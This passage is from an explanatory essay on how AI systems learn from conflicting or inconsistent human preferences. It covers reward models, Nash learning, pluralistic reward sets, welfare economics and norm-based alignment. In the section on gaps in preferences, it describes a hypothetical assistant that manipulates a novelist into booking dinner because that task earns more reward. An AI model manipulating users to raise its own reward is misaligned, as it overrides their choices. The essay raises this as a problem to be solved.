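Even when the majority and the average agree, the learned ranking can differ from both. In another of their examples, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the other 10%, all of whom value A at 0. Everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises its overall win rate to 65%, so B gets the highest reward. Without C in the data, A would have come first. An annotator who wants A to win therefore has a reason to lie and say she prefers C to B.

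A better fitting method can't solve this in general, because comparisons don't record strength. Suppose Ruth says yes to the copy half the time, depending on the context. It might be worth 3 to her when she says yes and -1 when she says no, an average of 1, or it might be worth 1 and -3, an average of -1. The data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. (The ordinary reward model does rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to each of them.)

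### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and fits them to annotators' choices with

P(A beats B) = Φ((μA - μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range doesn't mean that there are too few data. It would stay wide with unlimited data, because it represents how much a response's value depends on the hidden context.

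The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF. In the original dataset, a model could often predict the criterion from the request, because annotators judging harmlessness mostly saw harmful requests. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response.

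| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten scores, both kinds, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, both kinds, judged by the bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

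Predicting a range of scores didn't help by itself, and judging each response by the average of its range made the results slightly worse. Judging each response by the bottom of its range improved the results. This method penalises any response that does badly by either criterion, which is sensible for jailbreaks, where people already agree that the low score is the one to act on. On a political question, the same rule would steer a chatbot away from any answer that one group strongly disliked, whether or not the group had a good reason.

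The ranges did show that the data mixed two criteria. In the version with means and standard deviations, the responses explained 89% of the variation in reward with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning to look for hidden context, although it doesn't identify that context.

Neither version can fit the two-thirds cycle. In the version with means and standard deviations, the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so it can't represent any cycle. The ten-score version can fit a weak cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example that amounts to three dice, numbered 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. But no three dice can form a cycle in which each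 beats the next more than about 62% of the time.

### A policy that no rival beats

Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second. Because the model doesn't score each response separately, it can represent any cycle exactly.

The difficulty is that there is no longer a highest-scoring response for the AI to aim for. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy, meaning a probability of giving each response, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

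π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Nash learning from human feedback is named for the Nash equilibrium it seeks, in a game where two policies compete to produce the response people prefer. No rival policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first posing the problem.

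In the two-thirds cycle, a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly half the time against any of the three, so it is the equilibrium.

Now suppose that A's win rate against B rises to 70% and nothing else changes. An ordinary reward model then scores A slightly above the others. An AI that simply maximises this reward will always give A, even though people prefer C to A two-thirds of the time. The equilibrium hardly moves, to about 31% A, 31% B and 38% C. (In practice, both methods usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.)

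Munos and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, with another language model as the judge. Their best model's summaries won about 60% of comparisons with those of an RLHF model. They say the comparison isn't fair, since the two methods rely on different learned models, and they don't claim that theirs is superior. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) offers another algorithm for finding the equilibrium, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion models, which are used to generate images.

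Nash learning still counts how many people prefer each answer without accounting for how much the answer matters to them. In the grant example, A beats B 60% of the time, so the equilibrium policy always gives A, and the poorer students never hear about the grants.

Random choice is a reasonable compromise for Ana, Joe and Clara, who will use the chatbot many times and will each sometimes get their favourite response. It is a strange way to treat Ruth. If her preferences over no copy, a stored copy and a running copy form a two-thirds cycle, the equilibrium policy picks one of the three at random. Whichever option it picks, there is another she would choose over it two-thirds of the time, and she may not be able to switch.

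### Several reward functions at once

If conflict comes from people with different but consistent views, an AI could learn a reward function for each view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without knowing who gave which answer. The goal is a set of weighted reward functions that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that if 70% of annotators prefer A to B, functions with 70% of the weight score A higher. Developers can then train a policy on each function. They can show users answers from several policies, let users choose a policy, or pick one at random.

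Three reward functions, one each for Ana, Joe and Clara, reproduce the two-thirds cycle exactly. But no mixture of reward functions can reproduce a stronger cycle. Any consistent ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 2, however many people are in the group. At two-thirds each, they add up to exactly 2. When Ruth followed her cycle 73% of the time, they added up to 2.19, so neither a group of people with consistent rankings nor one person with a consistent ranking in each mood could have produced her answers.

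A cycle that exceeds this limit is evidence of something other than disagreement between consistent people. Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator is consistent, so their method would approximate Ruth's answers with a mixture of views she doesn't hold.

Even within the limit, many different sets of reward functions fit the same data. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of responses. Half of them might rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B nobody's favourite. But the same split could also arise if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, which makes B the favourite of half. Halpern and colleagues accept that comparisons can't determine which set is right. They aim only to find a set that matches the votes, and don't claim to recover the groups behind them.

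Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but the paper proves that a small set can come close. Its practical method trains reward models one at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched annotators' votes better than any single model that always predicts the majority's choice. That baseline is fairly easy to beat because it treats a 60–40 split as unanimous, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 60%. One of the four datasets used model-generated scores instead of human judgments.

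### Strength of preference from response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use this to recover some of the information that comparisons leave out. They borrow a model from psychology in which evidence builds up in a person's mind, with random fluctuations, until there is enough for one option. The bigger the difference in reward, the faster it builds up. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as -1, the model implies

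reward of A - reward of B = ½ × average choice / average response time.

Suppose Clara's reward difference is 3 for one pair of responses and 6 for another. She picks the better response 95% of the time from the first pair and 99.8% of the time from the second. A few choices won't be enough to tell these rates apart, but she should decide almost twice as fast on the second pair.

Sun and colleagues trained models to predict a new person's choices from a few of her earlier ones. They tested this on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. When the models had 16 earlier choices, adding response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71% for people unlike those in the training data. They also argue that choices alone can't be enough for this task, but their proof covers only a simplified network that decodes rewards in a fixed, linear way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, enough choices would determine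 the reward differences.

Response times can't establish that the poorer students care more about grants, because some people want more evidence than others before they decide about anything, and the method doesn't separate this from the strength of their preferences. Someone who decides everything quickly, perhaps out of boredom, will therefore seem to care more about everything. Sun and colleagues concede that response times may be hard to measure reliably, and they haven't tested the method on judgments of AI responses, where reading a long answer takes time however good it is.

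### Objectives that the data did not cover

An AI also has to predict judgments nobody has made, such as how someone who usually rates chatbots for helpfulness would rate responses to a harmful request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal question, like how a patient would have done on a different drug.

One obstacle is confounding, where something affects both what annotators see and how they judge it. If users write their own requests, medical experts will ask more specialised questions than other people and may also prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model could then learn that specialised questions call for jargon, when only the experts wanted it. The other obstacle is that the data may lack some combinations of request and judging criterion. If nobody judged responses to harmful requests by how helpful they were,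 the data provide little evidence of what such judgments would be.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this using Siththaranjan and colleagues' relabelled version of HH-RLHF. They gave the reward models each annotator's criterion and varied how often it matched the type of request. When it always matched, all three of their designs were just under 55% accurate on the combinations of criterion and request type missing from training, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as they added mismatched examples. A design that discouraged the network from encoding the type of request helped substantially, but they conclude that developers should mainly change how they collect data, for example by assigning requests to annotators at random.

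This is good advice about helpfulness and harmlessness, which annotators can judge in almost any response. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that each person already has an answer for every pair of responses, including pairs they never see. Ruth's answer depends on how someone asks, so developers would have to vary the wording of the question as well as the responses, and would still have to decide which of her answers to act on.

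### Two groups or one wavering person

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair of responses, and 60 of them choose A. Perhaps 60 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or perhaps all 100 are unsure and each would choose A 60% of the time. Asking them again distinguishes these cases, if they have forgotten their first answers. In the first case everyone gives the same answer twice, while in the second only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% do on average.

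It matters because a chatbot could satisfy both firm groups by learning which one each user belongs to. If everyone wavers, there are no groups to learn. The methods differ in how they represent the two kinds of conflict:

| Method | Consistent people who disagree | One person who contradicts herself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | One compromise ranking | Noise around one ranking |
| Distributional preference learning | A range of rewards for each response | The same kind of range |
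| Nash learning | The share of people who prefer each response | The share of the time she prefers each response, including strong cycles |
| Set of reward functions | One function for each view | A mixture of consistent views, which can't fit a strong cycle |
| Response times | A reward function for each type of person | Noise around one function |
| Causal model with recorded objectives | A reward function for each objective | A function for each objective, if she switches between them and someone records which she is using |

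None of the first four methods uses the annotator's identity, so they can't tell the two kinds of conflict apart without extra data.

A 50–50 split is even harder to interpret, because it could also come from people who are indifferent or can't compare the responses. Response times might reveal two groups with strong opposing views, because their members should answer quickly. But they might not distinguish indifferent people from people who can't compare the responses, because both might be equally slow.

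## Acting without a single complete preference ordering

When people can't compare two options, an AI could leave the pair unranked instead of fitting numbers to their answers. It would act on the comparisons it has and use some other rule for pairs it left unranked.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed a strict version of this idea for policymakers who want to respect people's choices. They count x as better than y for someone only if she never chooses y when x is available, however the options are presented, and they call this the unambiguous choice relation. Presentation includes anything that can affect her choice but shouldn't affect how we evaluate the options, such as the order of a menu or a number she has just seen.

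It isn't always obvious whether something belongs to the presentation or to the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for the buyer, so the colour is part of the option. A number the buyer saw before choosing is not part of what the planner would give her, so it belongs to the presentation.

Suppose Joe eats at a cafeteria that sells cream cake, fruit salad and yesterday's sandwiches. On some days the staff put the cake at the front of the counter, and on others the fruit. This is what he takes:

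| On offer | Cake at the front | Fruit at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake and sandwich | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit and sandwich | Fruit | Fruit |
| All three | Cake | Fruit |

Joe never takes the sandwich when he could have something else, so the cake and the fruit both rank above it. But he takes cake over fruit with one layout and fruit over cake with the other, so neither ranks above the other. An AI that orders his lunch should avoid the sandwich, but it needs another way to choose between the cake and the fruit.

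The same method would have stopped the AI from treating Ana and Joe differently because of its opening question about the unpleasant noise. Either of them would ask for 40 cents to hear the noise if the opening question mentioned a low amount, and 52 cents if it mentioned a high one. For both, hearing the noise for 60 cents is therefore better than silence, hearing it for 30 cents is worse, and hearing it for 45 cents is unranked. Bernheim and Rangel show that this unranked range shrinks as the anchor's effect gets smaller, until only an ordinary ranking is left.

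Their relation can't form a cycle, even if the person's choices between pairs do. In a cycle of three options, each option would be worse than one of the others. By definition, she never picks an option when a better one is available, so she couldn't pick anything when offered all three. Ruth chose a stored copy over no copy, a running copy over a stored one, and no copy over a running one. If she picks the stored copy when offered all three, then a stored copy is better than none, none is better than a running copy, and the stored and running copies are unranked. But the AI has to know what she would pick from all three, because her choices between pairs alone would leave the cycle in place.

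### More presentations, fewer rankings

Adding a presentation can remove a comparison from this ranking but can never add one. Suppose the cafeteria once labels the sandwich "chef's special", and Joe takes it over both the cake and the fruit. The ranking then no longer places any item on the menu above another. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if we counted every conceivable situation, conflicts between choices might make those choices almost useless as a guide. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call the criterion "rather unhelpful" in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

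"Never" is also a strict requirement for people who get tired. In the kidney study, participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time. Even at 6%, someone who answers the same question 20 times has a 71% chance of departing from her usual answer at least once, which is enough to leave the pair unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel reply that we can exclude some choices if we give a reason, and the reason they favour is that the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, and nobody concludes that they want a car to hit them. Similarly, a man might choose one option when someone describes both aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If it turns out that the room was too dark to read in, we should go by the first choice. Anyone who disagrees with an exclusion can put the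 choice back and see whether the ranking changes, so the normative assumption is at least explicit.

They don't think people can settle these conflicts by choosing which of their choices should count. That would be one more choice, and adding it can only shorten the ranking or leave it unchanged. To discard the losing choice, someone must decide that choices about choices have priority, and justifying that decision by a further choice leads to a regress.

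This reply deals well with deception and confusion. The "chef's special" label might count as one of these if it made Joe think the sandwich was fresh. But he can see the cake and the fruit wherever the staff put them, so both of his conflicting choices between them still count. Similarly, neither description of the 600 lives hides anything.

### The rational person inside

Many behavioural economists try to work out what someone would choose if she made no errors of reasoning. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

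They ask us to imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe, an ordinary cafeteria customer, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all published information. There is no obvious reason to think SuperReasoner would be just as likely to take the cream cake wherever it stood on the counter. The layout affects Joe by drawing his attention to the cake, which is neither a mistake in logic nor a gap in his knowledge. If SuperReasoner is still influenced by the layout, removing Joe's errors won't reveal whether Joe really prefers cake or fruit.

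In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It's hard to defend such a large difference, but we can't tell from the data whether the first price is too high or the second too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, but in that case everyone agrees on the right ranking before looking at anybody's choices.

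*Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends Bernheim and Rangel's criterion on the grounds that it respects choice directly, without assumptions about hidden objectives. That is a good answer for the basic criterion, which needs no inner agent, and a fair one for the version with exclusions, as long as nobody expects the exclusions to produce a complete ranking. Infante and colleagues' argument suggests that many pairs will still be unranked after all the exclusions are made.

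*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification itself. It argues that rationality can depend on how a person's preferences fit together rather than on how she reasons, so purification doesn't have to assume an inner agent. This avoids the odd psychology, but it doesn't determine which preference to change, since a student could make her prices for the mug fit together by lowering one or raising the other.

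With Ruth's mind copy, the criterion may rank very little that matters. Nobody has offered her one, so the AI would have to predict what she would choose under every presentation. If she would say yes to the doctor and no to the friend, the criterion doesn't rank having a copy against not having one, though the AI could still rank a free copy above an expensive one. Bernheim and Rangel tell planners to live with whatever ambiguity remains, but an AI that manages Ruth's affairs has to either sign her up or not. If it acts only when a change is unambiguously better, it will behave much like Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD, which often allowed an AI only to leave things as they were. The AI could at least detect that it had no ranking, and that might be a good time to ask her.

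### Options on a par

*Aligning AI with Human Values*, a draft paper by the philosopher Chang (2025), proposes that an AI should bring these choices to a person. The proposal builds on her earlier argument that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The first part of the case for this is the small-improvement argument, which is the reasoning behind offering Ruth an extra hundred dollars to test whether she is indifferent. Suppose Clara could become a barrister or a cellist:

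1. Neither career is better for her than the other.
2. Being a barrister with an extra $500 a year is better than being a barrister without it.
3. If the two careers were equally good, the barrister's career with the extra $500 would be better than the cellist's.
4. It isn't better, because $500 doesn't settle a question like this.
5. So the two careers aren't equally good, although neither is better.

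In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argued that this doesn't mean the two careers can't be compared. She started with a cellist's career with no pay and empty halls, which is clearly worse than being a barrister. She then imagined improving it a little at a time until it became the one Clara is considering. If no single small improvement can make two comparable careers incomparable, then the careers are still comparable at the end.

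That last assumption is open to doubt. It resembles the claim that removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, which implies, when applied repeatedly, that a single grain is a heap. The philosopher John Broome has argued that it is vague which option is better in cases like Clara's. One career may also be better without Clara knowing which, in which case $500 wouldn't remove her doubt either.

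For an AI, it may not matter much whether the careers are on a par or incomparable, since a single score can't represent either relation. Any two scores are equal or one is higher. If an AI gives both careers the same score, it will advise Clara to become a barrister as soon as someone adds $500 to that option, and it will treat this as an easy decision.

Chang therefore wants separate algorithms for different kinds of choice, depending on what matters in each, and wants people to make the hard choices. She also wants these algorithms to use judgments about values instead of stand-ins for those values. Amazon's recruitment tool used similarity to past employees as a stand-in for being a good candidate, and it marked down applicants who had captained a women's chess club. Under her proposal, a recruitment tool could reject the clearly weaker applicants. If the last two were an original but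 erratic engineer and a dull but dependable one, it would leave the decision to a manager.

This gives the AI a better reason to defer to Ruth than an assistance game does, because in an assistance game her answer is only evidence of a value that already exists. On Chang's account, people's values develop partly through how they respond to hard choices, so Ruth's decision can matter even if it reveals no existing value.

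The AI can return the decision to Ruth even though she has no settled view, because she can form one by deciding. But it still has to describe the choice to her, and its wording will influence her answer, since she tends to agree when the choice is described in the doctor's words and refuse when it is described in the friend's. It could give her both accounts, but it would have to put one first. It can at least avoid choosing the wording for its effect on her answer, and it shouldn't then treat that answer as evidence of what other people would want.

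### Can a rational agent have gaps?

If a person's preferences have gaps, it seems natural for an AI that acts for her to have the same gaps. A common objection is that rational agents must have complete preferences because incomplete ones leave them open to exploitation. Suppose Clara has a job offer from a law firm that includes an extra $500. She swaps it for a place in an orchestra, which is neither better nor worse by her preferences. She then swaps the orchestra place for the law firm job without the $500, which is again neither better nor worse. She never accepted an option worse than the one she held, but she ended up with a worse version of her original offer.

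Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that Clara can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. When the firm makes its lower offer, she remembers the higher one and stays in the orchestra. They cite a 2023 proof that this kind of rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

The drawback is that her choice between the orchestra and the lower offer now depends on her past. If she had never had the higher offer, she could have taken the lower one. Johan Gustafsson, who has given the most detailed defence of completeness, relies on a principle that rules out this kind of dependence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we should question the principle instead. They seem to be right, at least for an agent with a reliable memory, because remembering an offer takes very little effort and Clara never has to accept a job that is worse than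 one she could have kept.

They have further arguments against treating expected utility as the standard for AI. Many utility functions are too complicated for any realistic computer to maximise consistently. Almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function, so the theory is little help in predicting what an AI will do. It also gives no way to judge which preferences are worth satisfying. Finally, an AI with complete preferences might steer someone towards a particular career before she has formed any preference between careers.

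An AI that takes on a new goal with each instruction can also have a reason to manipulate people if it maximises its total reward across all its tasks. Suppose such an assistant can earn 10 points for booking a restaurant table but only 4 for editing a novel. It gains by persuading a novelist to go out to dinner instead of asking for edits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant preferences only between courses of events in which the user gives the same instructions at the same times. It would then try to edit the novel well, but it would have no preference between being asked to edit and being asked to book a table. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this on a large scale, and that a utility maximiser might also be safe if it were uncertain about its objective.

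### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think expected utility describes people badly. People rely on heuristics because many decisions are too complicated to optimise. The reward functions that AI researchers use add up a score for each moment. This makes it difficult to represent a wish to keep a promise, because the value of paying someone $20 today depends on whether you promised to last week. People may also have no way to trade off some of the things they care about, such as political freedom and material security when deciding whether to emigrate. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

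On one view, people evaluate their options by several standards, such as honesty or beauty, weigh these against one another as far as they can, and only then decide. A preference would then be the result of someone's values and reasons in a particular context. It would be useful evidence about those values and reasons, but the wrong thing for an AI to aim at.

They would instead align each AI with the norms of its social role, as agreed by the people it affects. They point out that RLHF partly does this already, since an annotator who judges whether a response is harmless is usually applying a standard rather than saying what she would like for herself. The choice between norms and preferences matters when they conflict. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers have a claim too, and an agreed norm could let them veto this.

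A general assistant's norms would include not pretending to know which option is better when a choice is hard. The assistant would help the person make an informed decision and stay neutral about the result. This is close to Chang's proposal, except that leaving the decision to the person would be part of the assistant's job whether or not the options are really on a par.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) gives some support to the claim that the field has neglected alternatives to preferences. The paper reviews 94 influential papers using ideas about value from philosophy, anthropology and sociology, and finds that most of them never defined values. It concludes that the field often reduces alignment to maximising utility, and that replacing human annotators with AI judges could leave people fewer ways to contest the values in a model. The review starts from Zhi-Xuan and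 colleagues' critique, so it isn't an independent test of that critique. It also doesn't show whether alignment by norms would work better.

People may disagree about which norms an AI should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI can follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. They add that disagreement does little harm when an AI affects only its own user, and that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. The point about rules is persuasive, since people with very different values share traffic laws. The appeal to negotiation is weaker, because what people would agree to is also counterfactual and could depend on who speaks first or how the proposal is worded.

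Li supports the approach. Nurses may emphasise a patient's overall care while doctors emphasise diagnosis, and pooling their preferences would hide this difference. But both professions accept principles such as respect for autonomy, and an AI for hospitals could follow those. Li cautions that working out norms together takes time and institutions that some communities don't have, so the process could make existing inequalities worse.

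No profession has norms for copying minds, but some existing professional norms still apply to Ruth's case. A good assistant wouldn't authorise an irreversible procedure without her explicit consent, and it would tell her about the benefits and the objections without pressing her to agree. It can follow these norms without knowing what she would prefer, or whether she would have a preference at all.

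They are less helpful if Ruth is unconscious and about to die. The consent rule then means that nobody copies her, and somebody has to justify this to people who would have wanted a copy in her position. New norms could make an exception, but everyone affected would have to agree to them. On the continuation argument, the copy would be Ruth. On the exploitation argument, the copy would be a new person, and the negotiators would also have to consider her interests. They would therefore have to settle whether the copy is Ruth before they knew whose agreement they needed.
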